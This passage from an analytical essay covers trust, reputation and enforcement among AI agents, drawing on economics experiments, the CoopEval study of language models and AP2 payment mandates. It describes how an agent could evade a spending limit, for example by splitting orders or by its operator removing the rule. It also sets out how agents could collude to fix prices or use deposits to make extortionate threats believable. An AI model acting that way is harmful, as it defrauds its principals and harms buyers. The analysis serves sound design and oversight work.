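*L* = δ(1 − ε*F*)/(1 − δ(1 − ε)) = 0.8 × 0.72/0.48 = 1.2

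The left side is then 0.5 × (1.2 + 0.8) = 1, so the promise just holds.

| Arrangement | *L* | *F* | (β − ε)(*L* + *F*) | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion alone | 1.67 | 0 | 0.83 | No |
| Bond of 0.8 alone | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | No |
| Exclusion and a bond of 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.8 | 1.00 | Just |
| Bond of 2 alone | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | Just |

With perfect evidence, an honest B would never lose its bond, so the two would add up in full. Here the evidence is imperfect, so a larger bond makes A's business less attractive to an honest agent, and each extra unit of bond adds only 0.42 to the total of *L* and *F*.

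An honest B gets a total of 6.5 under either of the last two arrangements. A would prefer the bond of 2, because it would not have to send away a partner after a false alarm. But adding exclusion reduces the deposit B's operator has to make from 2 to 0.8. If it has a hundred such jobs open at once, it needs 80 instead of 200, and some operators could not raise the larger sum.

### How better contracts can weaken a promise

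Exclusion works only if an excluded agent is worse off. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes how enforcement can remove that disadvantage. It considers firms that reward employees partly by a formula based on measurable results, which a court can enforce, and partly through informal promises of discretionary rewards. If the measurable results are nearly perfect, a firm that breaks its word can use the formula alone and do almost as well as before. Employees can predict this, so they don't believe the firm's informal promises, even those that would have worked if the formula had been worse.

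Suppose a new escrow service lets any agent, whatever its record, take simple jobs that earn it 1.8 a round. If A excludes B, B now loses 0.2 a round instead of 1. Even with few false alarms (ε = 0.05), *L* is only 0.8 × 0.2/0.24 = 0.67, and the left side of the condition is 0.80 × 0.67 = 0.53. B's informal promise to A fails, although the quality of A's evidence and how much B cares about the future have not changed.

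| What an excluded agent earns each round | (β − ε)*L* | Does the informal promise hold? | An honest B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.67 | Yes | 9.17 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | Yes | 9.58 |
| 1.7 | 0.80 | No | 8.50 |
| 1.8 | 0.53 | No | 9.00 |
| 1.9 | 0.27 | No | 9.50 |

Better contracts help B at first, because a false alarm then does it less harm. Once the fallback passes 1.625, the promise fails and B's total drops from about 9.7 to 8.1. B recovers its original 9.17 only when the fallback reaches about 1.83. Contracts are therefore most harmful when they are good enough to make exclusion bearable but too poor to replace the business that depended on the threat of exclusion. Agents that nobody trusted before gain throughout, since they earned only 1.

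Baker and colleagues show that better measurement can also have the opposite effect, making the continuing relationship more valuable and giving the firm more reason to keep its word. In the version published in 1994, they add that formal and informal incentives can complement each other in this way. For example, suppose escrow raises what B earns from an honest round with A from 2 to 2.5, while an excluded agent still earns 1. In the noisy case, *L* rises from 1.67 to 2.5 and the left side of the condition rises from 0.83 to 1.25, so exclusion works where it had failed.

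Whether enforcement replaces reputation or reinforces it depends on how far it changes the gap between how well agents in good standing do and how well excluded agents do. A platform widens the gap if it offers its escrow service only to agents in good standing, and may narrow it if it offers the service to everyone. But when the service is restricted, an honest agent loses more after a false alarm.

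### Talk and fines in the laboratory

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her co-authors addressed Hobbes's claim about covenants in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992). In their experiments, groups shared a resource they could overuse, as fishing crews share a fishery. The experiments compared talk alone, fines alone, and the two together.

Each group had eight members. In every round, each member divided 10 or 25 tokens between the shared resource and an activity with a fixed return. The group earned the most if it put a total of 36 tokens into the resource. If all members acted selfishly, each would put in 8, for a total of 64, and the group would earn 39% of the maximum. In some versions, members could talk face to face and agree on a plan, though nobody enforced it. In others, members were identified only by number, but each could see what every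 other member had done and pay a fee to fine any of them.

Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, gives the results for groups with 25 tokens each, who had the greater temptation.

| Arrangement | Share of the maximum earned | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fines | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
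| Fines alone | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with imposed fines | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, with fines the group voted for | 93% | 90% |

Talking without fines more than doubled what these groups earned, contrary to Hobbes's claim that agreements need enforcement to hold. Groups that could fine each other but not talk ended up worse off than if they had been able to do neither. Their members fined each other far more than they needed to, and some seem to have been retaliating against people they suspected of having fined them. Combining talk and fines worked well. Groups that agreed on a plan and voted for fines broke the agreement only 4% of the time, compared with 25% for groups that talked once and had no fines.

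The best result came from groups that chose to have fines, and it may be partly due to those groups being more cooperative anyway. But that can't explain why imposed fines also helped groups that had talked. Talking also did more than help people find the best plan. In a later experiment by Moir, people who only learned what the best plan was returned to overuse after one round.

With 10 tokens each, groups that talked repeatedly earned 99% of the maximum without any fines. Adding enforcement to a promise seems to help mainly when there is a lot to gain by breaking it. How the fines went wrong may be more instructive for AI agents. If agents can penalise each other before agreeing what counts as a breach, the penalties may cause more loss than they prevent.

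### When middling enforcement does harm

*More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) tested whether weak enforcement can be better than moderate enforcement. In its game, a first mover could stay out, which gave both players $0.50, or offer a contract. If the second mover honored the contract, both got $1.50. If the second mover breached it, chance decided whether it was enforced. With enforcement, the first mover got $1.50 and the second $1.20. Without it, the first mover got $0.20 and the second $2.50.

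| Chance of enforcement | Average earnings from breaching (performing pays $1.50) | Average earnings of a first mover whose partner breaches (staying out pays $0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 |

When the chance of enforcement is 90%, breaching doesn't pay, so even a selfish second mover performs. At 10%, breaching pays very well, but first movers look for partners they expect to perform and otherwise stay out, so honest people get the contracts. At 50%, breaching still pays, but a first mover earns more by offering a contract than by staying out, even if the second mover is certain to breach. First movers then have no reason to check whom they are dealing with, so cheats earn more than honest people. Bohnet and colleagues expected honesty to spread at 10% and decline at 50%, as people adopt whichever attitude earns more.

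The experiment had six sessions of nine rounds each, with 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard. In the first three rounds, the chance of enforcement varied between sessions, and in the last six it was 10%. In five sessions, players changed partners every round and learned only how the whole group had behaved.

The early rounds mostly fit the theory. At 50%, first movers offered 78 of 84 possible contracts, and second movers performed 32% of them. At 90%, first movers offered every contract and second movers performed 86%. After everyone had moved to 10%, the share of offered contracts that second movers performed rose from 41% in round four to 77% in round nine. Of the 69 second movers, 33 switched from breaching to performing and never switched back.

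The effect of past enforcement is less clear. The next table shows totals for the last six rounds of each session with changing partners, when the chance of enforcement was 10% in every session.

| University | Enforcement in rounds 1 to 3 | Possible contracts offered, rounds 4 to 9 | Offered contracts performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 10% | 63% | 82% |
| Berkeley | 90% | 62% | 52% |
| Berkeley | 50% | 40% | 32% |
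| Harvard | 10% | 54% | 65% |
| Harvard | 50% | 38% | 88% |

Second movers at Berkeley were least honest after middling enforcement, as the theory predicts, but those at Harvard were more honest after middling enforcement than after weak enforcement. Bohnet and colleagues find the predicted effect on second movers in a statistical analysis of all five sessions, though with so few sessions, the disagreement between the two universities is a reason for caution. The effect on first movers was more consistent, as they offered fewer contracts after middling enforcement at both universities.

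The title also overstates the result. Even in the last round, players completed only 38% of the possible deals under weak enforcement, compared with 86% under strong enforcement. Weak enforcement outperformed only medium enforcement.

Weak enforcement could make a market of AI agents less honest by affecting what customers check and which agents they choose, even though it won't change a language model with frozen weights. Suppose that when B cheats, an insurer tries to make B repay A and pay an extra 0.3, but succeeds only some of the time. If the insurer succeeds more than half the time, A gains on average by dealing with any agent, so A may stop checking agents' records. But B stops cheating only if the insurer succeeds at least 77% of the time. Between 50% and 77%, a selfish agent earns more than an honest one, so operators who choose agents by their earnings will choose selfish ones.

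### Whether trust still matters when enforcement is strong

Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*. In their experiment, 629 people traded in 37 markets, each with seven employers and ten workers. Most markets ran for 15 rounds. An employer offered a wage and asked for a level of effort, and a worker who accepted could then choose any effort. High effort cost the worker little compared with what it added to the employer's expected earnings.

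The researchers varied employers' trust by showing some an earlier market in which workers had repaid high wages with high effort, and others a market in which workers had not. They also varied the rules across three settings. In the weak setting, employers could pay less than promised, and identification numbers changed every round so nobody could build a record. In the medium setting, the promised wage was binding. The strong setting also gave everyone a permanent number, so employers could remember how their own workers had performed.

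In the weak setting, employers paid the promised wage only 11% to 13% of the time, and workers soon stopped believing them. How trusting employers had been at the start made no difference. In the medium setting, trusting employers paid more and got more effort, but the average worker's response didn't repay the higher wages, so wages gradually fell. The benefit of trust was largest in the strong setting and lasted until near the end. Trusting employers tried high wages, found out which workers responded, and kept rehiring them. Distrustful employers offered low wages from the start, so they never learned which workers they could have trusted.

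Bartling and colleagues call all of these changes improvements in enforcement. But permanent numbers don't penalise anyone directly. They let employers remember and avoid poor workers, which is closer to reputation as A and B would use it. On that reading, the experiment shows that binding wages and a record work well together when people are willing to try. It didn't test a record without binding wages, so it can't show how much the record would have achieved alone.

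In another set of markets, every employer could see every worker's results, and this could make up for low initial trust. A marketplace for agents may therefore not need customers who start out trusting if it can give all of them reliable records.

Evidence from other studies is also mixed. *Law, Informal Institutions and Trust* (2015), a survey of evidence from national economies, business partnerships and laboratories, concludes that formal enforcement usually replaces trust. The exceptions include enforcement that people see as legitimate and populations without strong shared norms of fairness. A market of agents from unrelated operators probably resembles such a population. *Do Networks Govern Contracts?* finds that companies in highly innovative markets use more formal contracts as they become better connected, which suggests that reputation does not simply replace contracts in these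 markets.

### Four mechanisms compared on language models

The *CoopEval* study, whose one-round results appeared earlier, is the broadest comparison of reputation and enforcement among language models. Tewolde and colleagues tested the same six models on the same four games throughout: the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game, a three-player public goods game, and a "traveler's dilemma", in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other until both charge the lowest price. They ran nearly every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

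They added one mechanism at a time to each game.

- With repetition, the same agents met again and saw the last three rounds.
- With reputation, agents changed partners every round. In one version, they saw a partner's own recent rounds. In the other, they also saw the recent rounds of that partner's former partners, and so on.
- With mediation, each agent proposed a mediator that would move for anyone who delegated to it. The agents voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winner.
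- With contracts, each agent proposed payments that depended on the players' moves. The agents voted again, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that every family of mechanism can in principle support cooperation. If all players strictly prefer some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, mediation or contracts let them reach that outcome in equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation do too, provided future rounds are likely enough. The proof relies on the threat that everyone will return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates. These equilibria are "subgame perfect", meaning that players would still want to carry out the threat after a deviation. For the simpler version of reputation, the researchers establish only an ordinary equilibrium, in which the threat may be empty.

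The theorem shows what is possible, but everyone defecting and rejecting every contract is still an equilibrium, so it took an experiment to find out what the models would do. The scores again run from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), and the last column shows them after users have shifted towards the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Average score | After users drift |
|---|---|---|
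| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with former partners' records | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts and mediation performed best partly because the group needed only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. The models usually recognised a good proposal, and in most games at least one proposal was acceptable to everyone 70% to 90% of the time. The gains varied by model. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.557 and was sometimes too generous. Under mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.243 and often failed to delegate to a mediator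 even when delegating was clearly best.

In the one-round games, selection weeded out the most cooperative model. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it favoured models that cooperated, because they earned more. But a model favoured in this way may cooperate only because of the mechanism. Gemini without reasoning did as well as any model in the final mediated populations, yet it nearly always defects in a one-round game with no mediator. A market that selected such agents would still need its mediator to keep them cooperating.

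### Why reputation did so badly

Reputation scored low partly because of the design. Tewolde points out that agents saw raw histories and had no way to agree on what counted as good conduct. They had to work out whether a partner had defected out of greed or to punish somebody else. Uncertainty about the other players' intentions came up in 58% of their reasoning under reputation, more than under any other mechanism. The extra detail in the fuller records may have made the histories harder to use. The version with simpler records scored higher, but the two versions' margins of error overlap, so it may not really be better.

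The agents also failed to reward good conduct. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected, as a working reputation system would require, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. An agent therefore gained little from a good record and had little incentive to build one by staying honest. In the gossip experiment, several models cooperated almost fully after reading written judgments of each other. That experiment used a higher discount factor and groups in which every agent ran the same model, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that language models can use reputation when they are told what a record means.

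Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma between 0.7 and 0.9, and cooperation under reputation was higher when another round was less likely. This conflicts with incentive theory, because a threat to withhold later cooperation should be weaker when there is less chance of a later round. The models may have been reacting to something other than incentives, or they may have handled long histories badly, since cooperation was also higher with shorter histories.

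The scoring may explain part of it. The researchers ran each game for a fixed number of rounds and weighted each round by the chance of reaching it, so later rounds counted less. The first round makes up about 30% of the score when the chance of continuing after each round is 0.7, and about 10% when it is 0.9. If agents cooperate most with partners who have no record, cooperation will be highest at the start, and a lower chance of continuing will raise the score even if no agent behaves differently.

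The scores for contracts, on the other hand, are probably higher than they would be in a real market. The payments were automatic (β = 1 in the standard example), never based on a mistaken report (ε = 0), and free of charge. Contracts beat repetition by 0.214, so a charge of more than about a fifth of the gain from cooperating would have reversed the order. After users drifted towards the better models, the difference was only 0.007, so almost any charge would have made repetition the better choice. Tewolde also warns that other designs could produce a different ranking.

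*CoopEval* cannot settle whether enforcement replaces reputation or reinforces it, because none of its games combined the two. Neither can the collusion experiment, which always gave agents fines and notices of their standing together, or the catering simulation, in which nobody enforced the contracts. A direct test would follow Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger by giving agents a contract that covers only part of a job, with and without a visible record, and measuring how well they do the rest.

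## Delegating work and authority between organisations

Firms that delegate work to each other's agents can't wait for such a test. When B belongs to another firm, A doesn't control the software that approves each purchase. One design from March 2026 handles the $500 job in six steps.

1. B promises to stay within any spending limit A sets, and describes a rule in its own software that refuses a purchase if the running total would pass the limit.
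2. A consults its own record of B and decides whether to believe the promise.
3. A issues a signed credential that authorises B to spend up to $500 on computing capacity before midnight.
4. B buys the capacity. Its software reads the limit from the credential, and B can show the credential to the supplier as proof that it is acting for A.
5. A observes the outcome, for example from receipts.
6. A updates its record of B, which affects how much it will delegate next time.

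B's software has the limit because breaking a promise backed only by reputation has no consequences until after the harm. B may lose future business, but by then it has already spent the money, exposed the data or switched off the equipment.

The delay between a broken promise and the resulting loss of business matters less when the agent is selfish and plans ahead. In the standard example, B keeps its promise because it expects to lose business later if it doesn't, so the harm never happens. The delay is a much bigger problem with accidents, which no later loss can deter. Suppose A earns 1 more by dealing with an honest B than by staying away. If B has an accident in one job in twenty, and A loses more than 20 each time, A should stay away however honest B is.

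Whether A can undo the harm matters as much as how large it is. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. They would let software automatically reassign a failed task if it is reversible, but would stop the task or refer it to a person if it is irreversible and critical. An extra $200 on a bill is fairly easy to reverse if B's operator can pay it back.

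### Where the spending limit sits

In this design, the credential specifies the limit, but B's software has to enforce it. B's operator can change that software, so A still has only a promise that the limit will be respected.

It is still a useful promise, because it guards against B's mistakes. Suppose an honest B appears to break its promise 35% of the time, mostly because it adds up charges badly. Exclusion then can't keep B honest, since (β − ε)*L* is only 0.83. If the rule in B's software cuts the false-alarm rate to 5%, that value rises to 2.67 and exclusion works. So even a limit that B could remove may help deter cheating, by making accidents rare enough for A to treat a $700 bill as evidence of intent.

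Someone other than B's operator has to enforce the spending limit to block deliberate overspending directly. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies one way to do this in AP2, an open standard for agent payments that Google announced in September 2025. The customer signs an "open mandate" listing conditions such as a budget and permitted sellers. The shopping agent finds a purchase and signs a "closed mandate" for it. The seller checks the order against the customer's conditions, and the service that supplies the payment details checks the payment. These checks must run in deterministic code because the specification treats an agent built on a language model as a potential attacker.

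AP2 leaves some gaps in the $500 case. The current specification doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so A's firm would have to authorise B directly. B could also use the same $500 mandate for two purchases of $350 from different suppliers. The specification forbids reusing a mandate unless the first attempt was rejected, but it relies on the agent to comply, and a supplier can't detect the second purchase on its own. The software project *agent-verifier*, from goodmeta, makes this point in arguing for its own hosted service, which adds up an agent's spending across sellers. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the company that provides the shopping agent may also supply the payment details. If B's operator did both, it would be checking its own agent's payments.

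| Who holds the $500 limit | What A must trust | How B could still spend $700 |
|---|---|---|
| B's own software | B's operator to leave the rule in place | The operator removes the rule |
| Each supplier | Every supplier to refuse orders above the limit | B splits the order between suppliers |
| A payment service | The service to add up all of B's purchases | B pays from another account and bills A |
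| A shared verifier | The verifier, and suppliers to consult it | B uses a supplier that doesn't consult it |
| A's own bank | The bank, and A's own settings | B orders on credit in A's name |

*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) makes a similar point about a system in which a central provider enforces the rules for agents. The provider can be effective within one organisation's domain, but everybody has to trust it. Moving the limit is still worthwhile if the new holder has less to gain from a breach. A payment service that charges a flat fee is therefore a better choice than a supplier, which also earns more when B spends $700.

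Even a well-placed spending limit only caps how much money A can lose. Tomašev and colleagues note that an AP2 mandate sets such a cap but can't show whether B did the work well, and that the protocol has no built-in way to hold payment until delivery or take it back afterwards. The signed mandates and receipts do provide evidence of what the customer authorised and what B bought, which should raise the detection rate β for any breach the limit doesn't prevent.

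### Chains of promises

B may delegate part of the job. It could hire C to compare prices, C could pay D for market data, and so on. If ten agents each keep their promise with probability 0.95, and their failures are independent, all ten do so with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For all ten to keep their promises 95% of the time, each would have to do so about 99.5% of the time.

Long chains also weaken the threat of exclusion. Suppose A sees only whether the job succeeded, and drops B whenever the job fails. An honest B at the head of a ten-link chain then looks like a cheat 40% of the time. A cheating B gets caught about 91% of the time, because A notices either the cheating or a failure further down the chain. With these rates, (β − ε)*L* is 0.50 × 1.54 = 0.77, so B does better by cheating.

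A therefore needs to know which agent in the chain failed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should monitor C and send A a signed report on C's work, and that a third party should certify B's monitoring. A then judges B partly by how well it supervises C. They also want liability to follow the contracts, so that A claims its loss from B, B claims from C, and B can't excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. In the example, a penalty of 2 for every failed job would be just enough to keep B honest. But an honest B would still pay an average of 0.80 a round, and would need to recover most of it from agents further down the chain, some of which may have no money.

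Two other proposals from the same paper limit the damage directly. B can pass on less authority than it received, for instance by letting C read prices but not buy anything. At a "liability firebreak", an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority.

### Shared models and backup suppliers

The 60% figure assumes that failures are independent, but agents that run on the same model may fail on the same jobs. Shared failures raise the chance that every link in a chain holds. If all ten agents always failed together, the chain would hold 95% of the time. But many unrelated chains could then fail on the same day, and one agent couldn't make up for another's failure.

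Burgess's advice to line up a second provider depends on this last point. In the next table, each of the ten links has a backup that fails as often as the main agent, 5% of the time. Different links still fail independently, and each failure is discovered in time to switch to the backup.

| Backup at each link | Chance that one link fails | Chance that all ten links hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% |
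| Fails independently of the main agent | 0.25% | 98% |
| Failures have a correlation of 0.5 | 2.6% | 77% |
| Always fails with the main agent | 5% | 60% |

Buying the backup from another company may not make it independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for whether they came from the same company. The 60% figure measures how alike the errors are, not how often two models fail on the same question, so it is most relevant when one model checks another's work, because a checker that shares the mistake will approve it.

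*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate how far the models share faults, because even two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. They would miss by the same amount in the same direction each time. We can't put either study's figure directly into the table, but both give A a reason to test a backup before relying on it.

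The cause of the failure determines which backup will help. If C's servers go down or its operator cheats, an agent run by a different, honest operator can take over, even if it uses the same model. If the model misreads currencies, A needs something that works differently, such as ordinary conversion code. But a different model may misunderstand its partners, as some did in the mixed groups described earlier.

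Tomašev and colleagues describe contracts that name a backup agent, which takes over automatically if the first one misses a checkpoint. This helps only if the backup takes over before the first agent has spent the money.

### Keeping each breach small

A can also limit how much B could gain from any one breach. Suppose A's business earns B's operator $50 a job more than the operator could earn elsewhere. At δ = 0.8, with β at 0.85 and ε at 0.05, a breach costs the operator about $133 in expected future business (2.67 × $50). If B could keep any money it holds, A should never let it hold more than $133 at once. A could release the $500 in four instalments of $125, each after B has accounted for the last. Each extra check takes time and may produce a false alarm, so this suits jobs that divide easily.

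Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents more authority as their reputation improves, starting with low transaction limits and compulsory oversight. But the limit should depend on how much future business B has to lose as well as on how many small jobs it has completed.

A limit for each name doesn't work when names are easy to create, because an operator with a hundred names could take $125 under each. *AgentValve*, from October 2026, describes a payment system that limits the total an operator can take across all its names, using chains of trust like those described earlier. Suppose A wants to pay B 5 and has no direct link to B, but A trusts C with at least 5 and C trusts B with at least 5. The system makes the payment and reserves 5 on each link, so no other payment can rely on the same trust in the meantime. A's report then determines what happens next.

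- If A is satisfied, the system releases the reserved trust and adds 5 to A's direct trust in B.
- If A gives a neutral report, or none before the deadline, the system only releases the reserved trust.
- If A reports a failure, the system permanently removes 5 from both links.

At any moment, the amount honest agents have at risk with a dishonest operator is limited to the total trust on the links from those agents to the operator's names. If there are two such links of 10 each, the limit is 20, even if the operator's names claim to trust each other with 1,000. In tests with up to 10,000 false names, the amount at risk stayed within the limit, while under two simple rating systems it grew in proportion to the number of names. The limit is proven, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works as designed.

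A new seller can buy its first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives. A cheat that pays 5 to enter and then steals 5 gains nothing, so the fee discourages cheats from returning under new names. However, honest newcomers must pay it too.

The system limits how much A can lose at any one time, but not A's total losses over time. If B takes a hidden commission and A never notices, the reserved trust is released and B can do it again. Trust can also grow faster than B's reason to be honest. After twenty satisfactory payments of 5, A's direct trust in B reaches 100, although the business B expects from A may be worth no more than before. A therefore needs its own limit on what it risks with B.

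Caution also rules out many payments. The researchers built a trust network from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026 and tried 100 payments on it. With the loosest settings in that comparison, the system allowed 50. Of the rest, 44 failed because the network had too little trust to carry them, and limits on routes blocked the other 6. In denser simulated networks with similar settings, nearly all payments went through, so caution may block fewer payments as a market matures.

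A hostile buyer can earn trust by paying honest agents, then send payments through them and report failures, which destroys trust between agents that did nothing wrong. The system limits this damage to a fixed multiple of what the buyer has paid honest agents, up to 15 times that amount if routes can have 16 links. A hostile buyer can also stop others from using trust by repeatedly reserving it and letting the deadline pass.

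### Which arrangement suits which job

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the registry standard discussed earlier, recommends security in proportion to the value at risk, from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. Value is a sensible place to start, but a large purchase that code can check may need less protection than a smaller job that nobody can judge. The table also accounts for whether A can observe a breach, whether the agents will deal again, and how easily B can get a new name.

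| Harm from a breach | Can A observe it? | Will they deal again? | Is a new name cheap? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, reversible | Usually | Probably | No | Reputation alone |
| Small, reversible | Usually | Probably | Yes | Reputation tied to the operator, or an entry fee and low starting limits |
| Small, reversible | Usually | Unlikely | Either | Escrow or a small bond |
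| Small, reversible | Rarely | Probably | No | Records pooled from many customers, and a flat fee |
| Large, reversible | Usually | Probably | No | A bond, reduced for a good record |
| Large, reversible | Usually | Unlikely, or the name is easy to replace | Either | A full bond, or a limit that B doesn't control |
| Large, reversible | Rarely | Either | Either | A does the work itself or uses its own sub-agent |
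| Irreversible and serious | Either | Either | Either | Prevention outside B's control, and approval before each irreversible step |

These are rules of thumb, and one job can fall into several rows, as B's does with its spending and the quality of its search. Tomašev and colleagues point out that for quick, low-risk tasks, negotiation and checks can cost more than the task is worth. They also expect agents to skip expensive checks to undercut each other, so they want compulsory minimum checks for jobs such as financial transactions.

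Most of these arrangements need shared systems that A and B can't build alone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes three functions for such systems: linking actions to agents and the people behind them, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm. A record tied to the operator, for example, requires the first function.

### Commitments that harm other people

The same tools can help agents cooperate against outsiders. Suppose A and B are rival sellers who promise each other that they will keep prices high. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but now buyers benefit when the agents can't trust each other. The earlier contract, in which a lone defector pays its partner, would keep prices high. A shared record could do the same if sellers used it to shun anyone who cut prices. Tomašev and colleagues list price-fixing and the blacklisting of competitors among the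 threats to agent markets.

Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so human cartels have to rely on repeated dealing and the threat of price wars. Agents could instead put deposits into a program that pays out automatically, without a court. In the collusion experiment described earlier, monitoring and fines protected buyers because they enforced a ban on dividing the market. Sellers could use similar monitoring and fines to punish anyone who refused to divide it.

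Commitments can also make threats believable. Suppose B demands 0.5 from A and threatens to wreck a job if A refuses. Wrecking the job would cost A 2 and B 0.5. A can normally ignore the threat, because B would lose by carrying it out. But suppose B first deposits 1, which it forfeits if A refuses and B doesn't wreck the job. If A refuses, B would then lose 0.5 by wrecking the job but 1 by leaving it alone. A can see this and does better to pay, in which case B keeps its deposit and loses nothing by having made the threat.

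A could protect itself by committing first, for instance with a block on payments to B that nobody can lift in time. B would then have no reason to make the deposit. But if both commit before learning what the other has done, B wrecks the job and both lose.

This objection is stronger against some arrangements than others. A limit on how B spends A's money protects A and gives A and B little power over anyone else. Agreements between rivals about prices or output are much more dangerous, as are deposits that an agent loses unless it harms someone. An escrow service or platform could read such terms and refuse to enforce them, but it could not stop agents from putting them into a program on a public blockchain. Competition authorities might, however, find that program easier to inspect than a private agreement between people.
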